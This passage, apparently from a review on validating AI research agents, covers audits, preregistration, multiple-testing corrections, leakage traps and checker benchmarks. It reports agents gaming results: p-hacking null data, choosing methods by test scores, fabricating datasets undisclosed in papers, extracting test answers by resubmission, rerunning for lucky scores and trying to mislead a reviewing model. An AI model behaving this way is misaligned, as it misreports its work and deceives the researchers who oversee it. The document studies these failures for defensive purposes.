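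Ning and colleagues also audited two tasks based on real data, Yacht and Ionosphere. Each involves a small machine learning system with four on/off settings, giving 16 combinations. The agent starts with the performance of two combinations, measures eight more of its choice, and predicts the other six. Its score depends on how accurately the completed table shows the effect of switching each setting.

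| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score that counts as recovery | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best score by a fresh agent without measurements | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Recoveries without measurements | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Recoveries with truthful feedback | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Recoveries with neutral feedback | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 99% interval for the effect of feedback | −0.078 to 0.571 | 0.094 to 0.779 |

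With no recoveries in 96 attempts, the 99% upper bound on the chance that a fresh agent recovers the result is 1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 0.0468. Both tasks received a Core pass because the protocol required a bound of at most 0.05. The bound is still consistent with a recovery about once in 21 attempts. If the true chance were 1 in 100, an audit of 96 attempts would find no recoveries 38% of the time.

Neither task received an Evidence pass. The protocol required the lower end of the feedback interval to be at least 0.30, and both tasks fell well short. Yacht was unlikely to meet this requirement because its observed difference was exactly 0.30. The protocol also required a check that the neutral messages did not affect the agent. On Ionosphere, the result of this check was slightly too imprecise to pass. On Yacht, the check was left incomplete because protected data changed while it was running.

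Feedback from real measurements very probably helped the agent on Yacht, but the verdict was inconclusive because the audit could not show that it helped as much as required. The outcomes differed in nine pairs, and the agent with real measurements won all nine. If feedback were useless, a result this one-sided would have a probability of about 0.004.

The fresh agents' failure is unsurprising, because they had only two true values and had to guess fourteen, while the first agent's table contained ten true values and six predictions. Their failure shows that the score is hard to reach without measurements, but not that the first agent chose its eight measurements well or made clever predictions from them. A better baseline for testing the first agent's skill would be to measure eight combinations at random and fill in the rest with a simple formula.

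The positive control was also weak. In 45 extra runs per task, agents had to copy a marker from one file to another and then finish, and all of them succeeded. This shows that the agents could read and write files, but not that they could have recovered a result if a route to it existed. A more convincing control would hide a solution known to be reachable and check how often fresh agents find it.

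Ning and colleagues ran all of these audits themselves. Their protocol requires an independent authority for formal certificates, so they issued none. Their other successes were on small, artificial tasks. In one, the agent chose indexes for a database and reduced the work of answering queries by 89%. In another, it found the best of 32,768 recipes for a simulated catalyst. Both received Core and Evidence passes, and the database audit cost $61 for 504 sessions.

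A Core pass doesn't show that a result is new, and Ning and colleagues treat historical priority as a separate question. The fresh agents use the same model as the first one, so they share its gaps in knowledge. The audits used inexpensive DeepSeek models, and a stronger model or a human expert might have known the answer. In InnovationEval, an agent running Fable 5 could not draw on SDPO from memory, but GPT-6 Astra could, so the same audit might give a different verdict a few months later.

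For the auxiliary loss, the protocol would also fail to test the most likely rival explanation, which is ordinary tuning. Its fresh agents cannot measure accuracy, so they cannot tune the original model. All 96 might fail to reach 62.4% even if forty ordinary tuning runs would have been enough. To credit the loss, the researcher still needs a fresh agent that can train and measure as often as the first agent did, but may not use the loss.

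## Selection and leakage: fixing the claim, counting the attempts, sealing the test data

A negative control loses much of its value if the agent can rerun it until it passes. Suppose a flawed claim fails the control 80% of the time and a sound one fails 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the claim is sound by 0.95/0.2, or about 4.8. If the agent instead runs the control up to five times, with a new scramble each time, and reports the first pass, a flawed claim passes 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). A pass now multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Switching to a different control after seeing the results weakens the evidence in a similar way, and readers of the finished paper can't tell that it happened.

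To guard against selection and leakage, researchers can fix the claim, metric and controls in advance, log every attempt and correct for how many there were, and keep the test data sealed. None of these steps is enough alone. An agent can write twenty plans in advance and publish only one, and a complete log can't make a result valid if the agent has already tuned its method on the test answers.

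### Significant findings in empty data

Without these remedies, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, although a single test chosen in advance would be significant only 5% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

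The prompt asked for a finding, so agents might do better with more neutral instructions. But ordinary users make similar requests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. It occasionally complied, and in a number of sessions it recommended removing unfavourable days. Its developers now audit finished sessions for such searches.

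### Fixing the claim in advance

A preregistration for the auxiliary loss could be short:

1. The loss raises average accuracy on the sealed test set, compared with the original model after equal tuning. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, with 23 training runs per version.
2. The negative control is the same loss with scrambled entity labels. The agent drops its explanation about entity tracking unless the real loss beats this version in the same kind of test.
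3. The agent makes each comparison once and reports the result either way.

The plan has to include the rule that turns numbers into a verdict. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two agents were told to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent's verdict flipped. In one run, that agent wrote that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic and then chose the looser rule.

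In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template for studies of agents' behaviour and asks conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard. The checker CONFIRM also works from frozen plans. But a plan's date proves little if the agent could have run the experiment before writing the plan. Patients' results do not exist when researchers register a clinical trial, whereas an agent usually has the benchmark on its disk and can try fifty versions of an analysis before preregistering the one that worked best.

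Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoid this problem for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. The researcher registers the prompts, settings, analysis and a list of eligible model families, then runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet when the prompts are registered, the researcher can't tune them to it.

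The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days with no diet programme in between, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce it on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test on a new model, Grok 4.20, six of seven false effects disappeared.

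The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A combination counted as producing a false effect if it favoured the second day in at least 53 of the 100 pairs of days. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so some of these effects were probably luck and would have disappeared anyway. More than a quarter of the false effects also carried over to the next model, perhaps because some prompts mislead most models in the same way.

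Researchers can still change a preregistered plan, but readers can see what changed. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a preregistered series of runs by an autonomous agent. After seeing the results of three runs, the researchers decided to count an earlier pilot as the first run, which ended the series one run early. They reported this as a deviation, so readers can judge how much it matters.

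### Correcting for the number of attempts

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's. To keep the probability of any false positive across m tests to at most α, an agent should require a p-value below α/m from each test. Even if all m effects are false, the chance that at least one passes is then at most m × α/m = α, whether or not the tests are independent. Multiplying each p-value by m and comparing the result with α is equivalent.

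Suppose the agent tries twenty versions of its auxiliary loss and the best has a p-value of 0.01. The conclusion depends on whether the agent counts all twenty attempts or only the best one.

| What the agent counts | Number of tests | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winning version | 1 | 0.01 |
| The three versions in its paper | 3 | 0.03 |
| All twenty versions | 20 | 0.20 |
| All twenty versions on two metrics | 40 | 0.40 |

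The seventeen versions missing from the paper belong in the count because the agent would have reported any of them if it had scored best. The count includes branches that the agent dropped after a short, disappointing run. A branch that crashed before producing a score can be left out, since it had no score that could have been high by chance. A result that would be convincing from a single analysis can be weak evidence when it is the best of twenty, as the earlier likelihood ratio calculation showed.

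With twenty tests, Bonferroni's correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the same observed gain needs about 2.4 times as many training runs to be significant. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the attempts resemble each other. A whole-procedure control avoids this problem.

A more serious difficulty is knowing what to count. An agent might plot ten outcomes, notice that three look promising, test those three and correct for three tests. But it would have tested the other seven if their plots had looked better. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often correct their own p-values this way, and that the correction doesn't work because the agent chose the tests after looking at the data.

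They propose replaying the agent instead of counting. After the agent has reported an analysis, the researcher resets it and runs it many times on random subsamples of the data, recording how often it chooses the same analysis again. Because the agent's analysis is a program, the researcher can also run it on every subsample to see where it looks favourable. The selection multiplier is

λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis | the analysis looks favourable) / Pr(agent chooses the analysis).

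Suppose the effect is absent. A fixed analysis then gives a p-value of at most p with probability p. Let λ be the probability that the agent chooses that analysis when its p-value is at most p, divided by the overall probability that the agent chooses it. By Bayes's rule, when the agent chooses the analysis, the probability of a p-value of at most p is λp, so λp is the corrected p-value. If the agent ignores the results when choosing, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

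On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. This multiplier would raise a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis, but GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable. An agent's own account of its restraint is therefore a poor guide to how selective it was.

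In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. It requires many extra runs and an agent whose behavior is stable, and it can't correct for someone rewriting the prompt after seeing the results. It corrects only for selection, so a confounded analysis that the agent always chooses would pass unchanged.

### Keeping a log the agent can't edit

Whichever correction a researcher uses, the program that runs the experiments should keep the log. In *ResearchLoop*, Xia and Wang (2026) argue for storing an agent's claims and evidence outside the agent, because an agent that keeps its own list can rewrite it to fit its narrative, lose part of it when its context resets, and leave no history of who changed what.

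One design keeps a list of claims, each with a status such as planned, admitted, blocked or contradicted. A claim can appear in the paper as a finding only after the required evidence exists and the claim has passed a separate admission rule. Failed and blocked claims stay on the list. A record of every run is still needed, because the status doesn't show whether a claim took one attempt or forty.

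### Four traps for AI scientists

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, built traps to find out whether agents select results or leak test data. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out a whole research project.

They invented a task that the agents' language models could not have seen in training. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. The rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth shape is red", and a sequence must meet all of them to be accepted. The agent has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples.

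The first trap is a noise ceiling. Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random without telling the agents. If a method predicts the true label with probability a and a share ν of the test labels is wrong, its expected score is

a(1 − ν) + (1 − a)ν.

If a fraction ν of the test labels is reversed, and ν is below one half, the expected score is highest when the method's accuracy on the true labels, a, is 1. The score is then 1 − ν. With 20% noise, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly scores only 80%, because it disagrees with every reversed label. A score clearly above 80% means the method has used the noisy test labels or the agent has changed the test.

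Each system completed 20 projects, and neither looked at the test data. The AI Scientist v2 reported four scores between 97% and 100%, far above the ceiling, because it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset. It did the same in one other project, and its papers sometimes failed to mention these changes. Agent Laboratory exceeded a ceiling of 70% once, by one point, after using only part of the data. In another project it made up a dataset, but its score of 66% stayed below the ceiling. Its papers disclosed neither change.

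A ceiling can therefore show that something is wrong but not what, and it misses cheating by weak methods. A method that guesses at random would have to memorise more than 60% of the test labels to exceed a ceiling of 80%. Several of Agent Laboratory's methods scored around 50%, so the ceiling is of little use for detecting leakage in those projects.

### Swapped scores and easier benchmarks

In another trap, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which experiment to develop or report. They took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignores test results should choose the same candidates as before. The table shows the choices in 200 trials per column.

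| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

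Both systems chose between methods partly on test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 did so more strongly. This is a form of leakage that an inspection of the training code would miss, because the methods themselves had not trained on the test data. Reversed scores are an extreme case, so the experiment doesn't show how much this leakage inflated the scores in finished papers.

The systems also had to choose four of 20 benchmarks, which differed in difficulty and had meaningless names. When The AI Scientist v2 saw only the names, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups. When it also saw the best previous score on each benchmark, the share rose to 47.1%. Agent Laboratory chose the first four benchmarks on the list in about 80% of cases, regardless of difficulty. Neither way of choosing gives a representative test, so the researcher should fix the benchmarks in advance.

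In the last trap, the systems could report either of two equally reasonable metrics, and added noise lowered one more than the other. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked the more flattering metric. But when the instructions listed one metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 projects, even when the noise had made it look worse. Arbitrary choices like this don't always favour the agent, but they still let chance affect the result.

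### What auditors can find in the logs

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for these four problems in the agents' projects. For each problem, they collected 200 cases, half of which had it. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%.

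When the model was given only the paper, its alarms had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so they were almost uninformative. With the logs and code, the ratio was 2.6, because the model caught 78% of the real problems but raised a false alarm in 30% of the sound cases. If one project in ten had a given problem, only about 22% of these alarms would be correct. Alarms this accurate are good enough for deciding which projects a person should check first, but not for rejecting a paper.

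The researchers inserted some of the flaws by hand, probably including all the leakage, and edited the logs to match. Inserted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. They also told the model which problem to look for each time, and newer models might do better with or without the logs. Still, the paper often doesn't contain the evidence a reviewer would need, since no one can find seventeen discarded attempts in a text that mentions three.

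### Automated alignment researchers

Newer agents sometimes misuse test data, as some did in *Into the Unknown*. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic show in more detail what happens when agents can test their ideas hundreds of times.

In the earlier one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

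(a − a_weak) / (a_strong − a_weak),

where a is the trained model's accuracy, a_weak is the weak model's, and a_strong is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also extracted test answers from the scores by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and keeping the change if the score rose. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

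Some of the gains were real but narrow. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. The best idea worked for both maths and code, while the other worked only for maths. They also applied one of the agents' best ideas to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. The 0.97 therefore mainly measures how well the agents did on the problem they were given.

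### Which gains carried over

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used a stricter design. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had to train small models to show less of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods that each had about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

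The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their progress on three to five benchmarks, where 0 is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. They had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its arithmetic mean is 53%.

Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the paper so that the agent couldn't revise it after seeing the result. Another model checked that the code matched the description. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract answers by changing one prediction at a time. The operating system also blocked the agents' access to a further benchmark.

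Chen and colleagues are unusually clear about what each test can show. For some later tests, they used whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark, so the benchmark served as validation data for that choice. The final test used Petri, a tool in which one model holds adversarial conversations with the trained model and another scores the trained model's behaviour.

| Evidence | Who selected on it? | Result |
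|---|---|---|
| Target benchmarks | The agents | The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap |
| Hidden benchmark | Nobody for the reported comparison | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours |
| Hidden benchmark on larger models | The researchers, using the small models' results | The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger |
| Petri conversations | Nobody | The chosen method was safer in almost every comparison |

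This is good evidence that the agents found methods that work beyond the benchmarks they optimised. But some hidden benchmarks were closely related to the target ones. For example, the hidden test for power-seeking used different games from the same collection.

Gains from optimising on a single benchmark mostly did not carry over to other measures. When agents optimised on one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. Of two other tests of the same behaviour, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three teams working on jailbreaks also had a single benchmark each. Their winning methods made large gains on that benchmark, but the average change on held-out measures was close to zero.

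Beyond some point, higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing better results on Petri, where lower scores are safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two behaviours, so they treat this as an open question, but selection for lucky scores could explain part of it.

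A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. The monitor could have missed cases, and it relied partly on agents describing their intentions openly.

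The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't test and revise them. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods, which biases it upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. But the 85% averages the best results of several searches, while the 20% averages the human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

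### When a control becomes a target

Once an agent searches for methods that pass a control, a pass can't distinguish a sound search from a flawed one, because both are likely to end with a method that passes. Suppose a flawed method has a 10% chance of passing. If the agent tries 50 different flawed methods, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will pass.

The agent can also pass the control in ways unrelated to the claim. For example, if the auxiliary loss must beat a version with scrambled labels, the agent could choose a learning rate at which scrambled labels are unusually harmful. The gap between the two versions would grow even though the version with real labels did no better.

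In Anthropic's larger experiments, agents spent a week making a 32-billion-parameter model safer, using Petri itself as the target. A model that refuses everything looks safe, so Chen and colleagues rejected any submission that clearly refused harmless requests more often than the original model. Every submission that scored above the eventual winner's 21.6 failed this check, including the highest-scoring one, which reached 48.0.

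The winner's refusal score was above the limit, and it passed only because the lower end of its margin of error reached the limit. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001. The check excluded extreme cases, but after hundreds of submissions, it is weak evidence that the winners refuse no more than the original models. A new set of harmless requests would be a better test.

The ten main runs have a similar weakness. A method failed only if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, and a drop of around 10 points could pass because the tests were small. All ten winning methods scored lower than the untrained model on following instructions. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

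In a test on a more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for the Petri score in this test, so the score isn't independent evidence here, although it was in the main study.

Optimising against a control can still improve the method, since an agent that must beat scrambled labels will probably abandon some useless ideas. But the researcher then needs a different control for the final check. The researcher can prepare several controls, give the agent some for development and keep the others sealed, or draw the final control at random from a large family after the agent has fixed its claim.

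### The cost to exploration

Fixing everything in advance would remove much of what makes agents useful. Gunsilius and colleagues object that full preregistration limits an agent's freedom to follow up on what it notices in the data. Wen and colleagues saw a related problem during development, when agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents that could plan their own work. An agent that has to register every small experiment might never run the unusual one that leads to a discovery.

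The usual reply is that exploration is acceptable if it is labeled as exploration. Thomas and colleagues did this in their own study, treating the first new model as the confirmatory test and five later ones as exploratory. An agent could likewise search freely on development data, then write down one claim and test it once on sealed data. If the claim fails, the agent can go back to exploring, but its next test needs either new sealed data or a correction that accounts for the first attempt.

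Labeling a result "exploratory" is weak protection on its own because the label can disappear between the methods section and the title. It also depends on the agent admitting that it explored, so the log should determine which results count as confirmatory. If an agent found a pattern after trying forty analyses, the paper should also report that number, because it is more useful to a reader than the label.

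Sealing test data is harder to justify when new data are hard to get. Researchers can often generate another thousand test questions or train on new seeds easily, so they have little reason to skip the sealed test. But if they have records from a few hundred patients with a rare disease, setting aside half for confirmation makes the standard error in each half about 40% larger than in the full set. They might reasonably let the agent explore all the records and treat what it finds as a hypothesis until another hospital can test it.

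## Testing the checkers with claims known to be false

Claims known to be false serve as negative controls on a checker by showing how often it wrongly accepts a claim (its false-support rate), while claims known to be sound serve as positive controls by showing how often it wrongly rejects one. Both are needed, because a checker could bring its false-support rate to zero by rejecting every claim, or avoid rejecting any sound claim by accepting everything.

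The likelihood ratio for a checker's approval is the share of sound claims it accepts divided by the share of false claims it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of sound claims and 60% of false ones has a ratio of 1.5, so its approval raises the chance that a claim is sound from 50% to 60%. A checker that accepts 45% of sound claims and 5% of false ones has a ratio of 9, so its approval raises that chance from 50% to 90%, but it also rejects more than half of the sound claims.

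One way to get false claims is to corrupt real ones. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an auditor receives 50 claims from each of several research agents, along with the agents' files. A program scores the auditor against the list of claims that the researchers corrupted, so nobody has to judge whether the auditor's objections were right.

Some evaluations still measure only one kind of error. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) put an agent into simulated worlds with about five invented laws each and count how many it finds, without subtracting points for wrong laws. They acknowledge that an agent that finds three laws and makes up two more may therefore score as well as one that finds three and stops.

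### Judging a proposal before the experiment

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise a flawed study before it is run. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and removed the results. They used the conference reviewers' soundness scores to label 641 proposals as high and 458 as low. Twelve models then judged whether each planned experiment could test its hypothesis. In a second round, the researchers told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

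| Judge and instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 74.6% | 35.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.4 |

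If half of an agent's proposals are sound, an average model's approval raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 50% to only 55%. Strict instructions raise it to about 65%, but the model then rejects nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 had the best ratio under ordinary instructions but was useless under strict ones because it rejected everything. This gave it a false-support rate of zero, which would be misleading if reported alone.

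The reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some proposals down because of disappointing results. To check this, twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals these experts considered unsound, so the reviewers' labels alone don't explain the models' leniency. But only one expert judged each proposal, and newer models may do better.

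Ho and colleagues also planted flaws in 100 sound proposals by giving them experiments that plainly did not fit the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate for these proposals fell from 77% to 1%, but it approved 35% of the proposals with natural flaws. Planted flaws that are cruder than real ones can therefore make a checker look much better than it is.

### CONFIRM's frozen plan and five gates

*CONFIRM*, the checker for brain-imaging claims, does not let the language model decide whether to report a finding. The model first turns a research question into a plan. One example plan tests whether people with dementia have a smaller hippocampus than healthy people. It specifies separate groups of participants for the main test and the replication, and lists age, sex, head size, site and scanner as variables to adjust for. It also fixes the expected direction of the difference, the number of tests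 and the conditions for passing.

The system locks the plan before it reads any outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis, and five fixed rules, called gates, determine whether the agent may report the finding.

| Gate | The claim passes if |
|---|---|
| Number of tests | The effect stays significant after correction for every test. The gate uses the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, those in the agent's log and those the code actually ran. |
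| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for any recorded site, scanner, field strength or software version that is associated with the supposed cause. |
| Power | The planned sample has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which takes about 175 people per group in a simple comparison. |
| Stability | At least 60% of the alternative analyses agree. There are usually 24, which differ in choices such as how to treat outliers. |
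| Replication | The effect has the same direction and p < 0.05 in every replication group. |

A user chooses one of three standards in advance. Screen applies the first two gates in the table, Replicate adds replication, and Full applies all five.

The accompanying benchmark, NeuroClaimBench, contains 489 claims that a program can test on real brain scans. Of these, 150 have one deliberate flaw each. In 42, the compared groups came mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners could look like a difference between patients. Another 42 were the best results from many tests, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and 42 used randomly shuffled diagnoses. In 21 the sample was too small, and in 3 the effect had failed to replicate.

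For the remaining claims, language models assessed fixed sets of published studies, and experts decided the final labels. Most claims had no direct evidence for or against them, so the main comparison uses only 31 claims that the literature supports and 15 that it does not. CONFIRM and four alternatives received the same evidence. The alternatives were a fixed scoring rule, a single LLM judge, a panel of three LLM judges, and a filter that accepts any effect with p < 0.05 in the predicted direction in every group of participants.

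| Checker | Deliberately flawed claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring rule | 38% | 40% | 65% |
| Single LLM judge | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Significance filter | 28% | 13% | 52% |
| Panel of LLM judges | 23% | 13% | 48% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 40% | 61% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 13% | 48% |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 13% | 48% |

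The rival checkers did worst on the site-confounded claims, accepting between 79% and 100% of them. The LLM judges accepted these claims even though the evidence they were given showed that site was associated with the groups.

### Gates tested on the flaws they were built for

CONFIRM's advantage on the flawed claims comes almost entirely from its confound gate. Without that gate, CONFIRM's Full standard would have accepted another 24% of the flawed claims, while removing any other single gate would have added at most two percentage points. The reported percentages imply that the single LLM judge accepted nearly all of the site-confounded claims but only about two of the other 108 flawed ones. The significance filter accepted about one of those 108. These low counts are not very surprising, because a claim with shuffled diagnoses would reach p < 0.05 in the predicted direction in two groups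 of participants at most about once in 400 attempts.

The confound gate rejects a claim if site differs between the groups and the analysis doesn't adjust for it. The site-confounded claims were built with this fault, so rejecting all 42 shows that the rule works as written, but not how often the system would catch a confound that nobody had written a rule for. For example, patients may move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers do, and head movement is not among the four variables the gate examines. CONFIRM's developers acknowledge that their controls target specific gates and that passing the gates does not establish that a claim is biologically true.

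The 15 claims without support in the literature are a better test of unforeseen flaws, because nobody designed them around the gates. CONFIRM's Full standard and the simple significance filter each accepted two of them. With so few claims, the 95% interval for each acceptance rate runs from 2% to 40%. Screen accepted six of the 15, although it had accepted only 3% of the deliberately flawed claims. Some of the 15 may be true, because the literature can be wrong about an effect. The benchmark is good evidence that CONFIRM catches the flaws on its list, particularly site confounds, but it shows no advantage over the significance filter on other false claims.

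The overall false-support rate also depends on the mix of flaws. The significance filter would have accepted about 1% of the flawed claims if none had been site-confounded, and nearly all of them if every one had been. Benchmark designers should therefore report each flaw separately and include enough examples of each, since rejecting all three of the non-replicating claims is consistent with a true false-support rate as high as 63%. A stronger test would use flaws designed by people who had never seen the gates.

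A strict standard can also withhold true claims. In a larger set of 51 claims supported by the literature, which includes patterns across the whole brain, CONFIRM's Full standard withheld 30 (59%). Of those, 26 (87%) failed to replicate in the second group of participants. Some of the published effects may be false, or the second group may have been too small or too different to show them.

A later check on data that CONFIRM had not used suggests that its verdicts are informative but not final. Of 65 claims it had confirmed, 41 passed the replication gate again, compared with 22 of 144 it had withheld. Only 16 of the 65 passed all five gates a second time, mostly because the new samples were too small for the power gate.

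A withheld claim may also just need a better analysis. CONFIRM rejected the claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, even though this is a well-known effect of ageing. Different versions of the imaging software had processed the scans, and the version was associated with the participants' age. When a language model added the software version to the analysis, the claim passed every gate and held up on new data.

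### Planted errors in tables

Fixed rules work well when a claim reduces to arithmetic. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, a program that checks claims against reported results. An agent first writes a declaration of the numbers to compare, the cases the claim covers and the allowance for rounding. Fixed code then reports that the claim holds, that the evidence violates it, or that the result is inconclusive.

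One published paper reported that a method trained 8.4 times faster than its rival, but the training times in its table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, have a ratio of about 8.66. Rounding does not explain the difference, and the paper's authors confirmed the error.

To compare ARATest with LLM judges, He and colleagues altered tables from two papers in 553 ways that made the stated claims false. ARATest detected all 553 faults. GPT-6-Luna detected 342 on its own and 319 with a calculator. None of the three setups raised a false alarm on 19 valid cases.

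This comparison exaggerates the gap between the program and the judges. A judge got credit only if it pointed to the planted fault. GPT-6-Luna without the calculator had 211 misses, but in 127 of them it correctly refuted the claim by citing a different error. It is also doubtful that the calculator hurt the judge's performance, since the judge used it in only 44 of 504 cases and ran into a limit on input length in 37 of those. ARATest's perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers used exact arithmetic to define the faults and the program received correct declarations.

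On the simpler question of whether the table supported the claim, GPT-6-Luna without the calculator was right in 458 of the 504 cases, or 91%. But 485 of the cases contained a violation, so a program that always answered "violated" would have been right 96% of the time. Only the other 19 cases could produce false alarms, and they are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%.

The fixed program has a clearer advantage in consistency. ARATest always returns the same verdict for the same declaration and evidence. When GPT-6-Luna judged each case five times, it gave the same verdict every time in only 396 of the 504 cases.

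Most claims are hard to turn into a test. ARATest could faithfully express and check only 54 of 243 claims from 33 research projects. It reached a verdict on 40, finding that 32 held and 8 did not. Two of the eight violations were numerical errors in published papers, and two were smaller mismatches in the original work. The other four came from converting papers into a machine-readable form, which in one case swapped two column headings.

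Half of the real alarms therefore did not point to a mistake in the original research, although the 19 valid cases had produced no false alarms. Those cases started from tables that had already been converted, so they could not reveal conversion errors. A control on a checker, like one on an agent's experiments, needs to cover the whole procedure, including the step where a model interprets the claim.

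### Calibrating a verifier before the search

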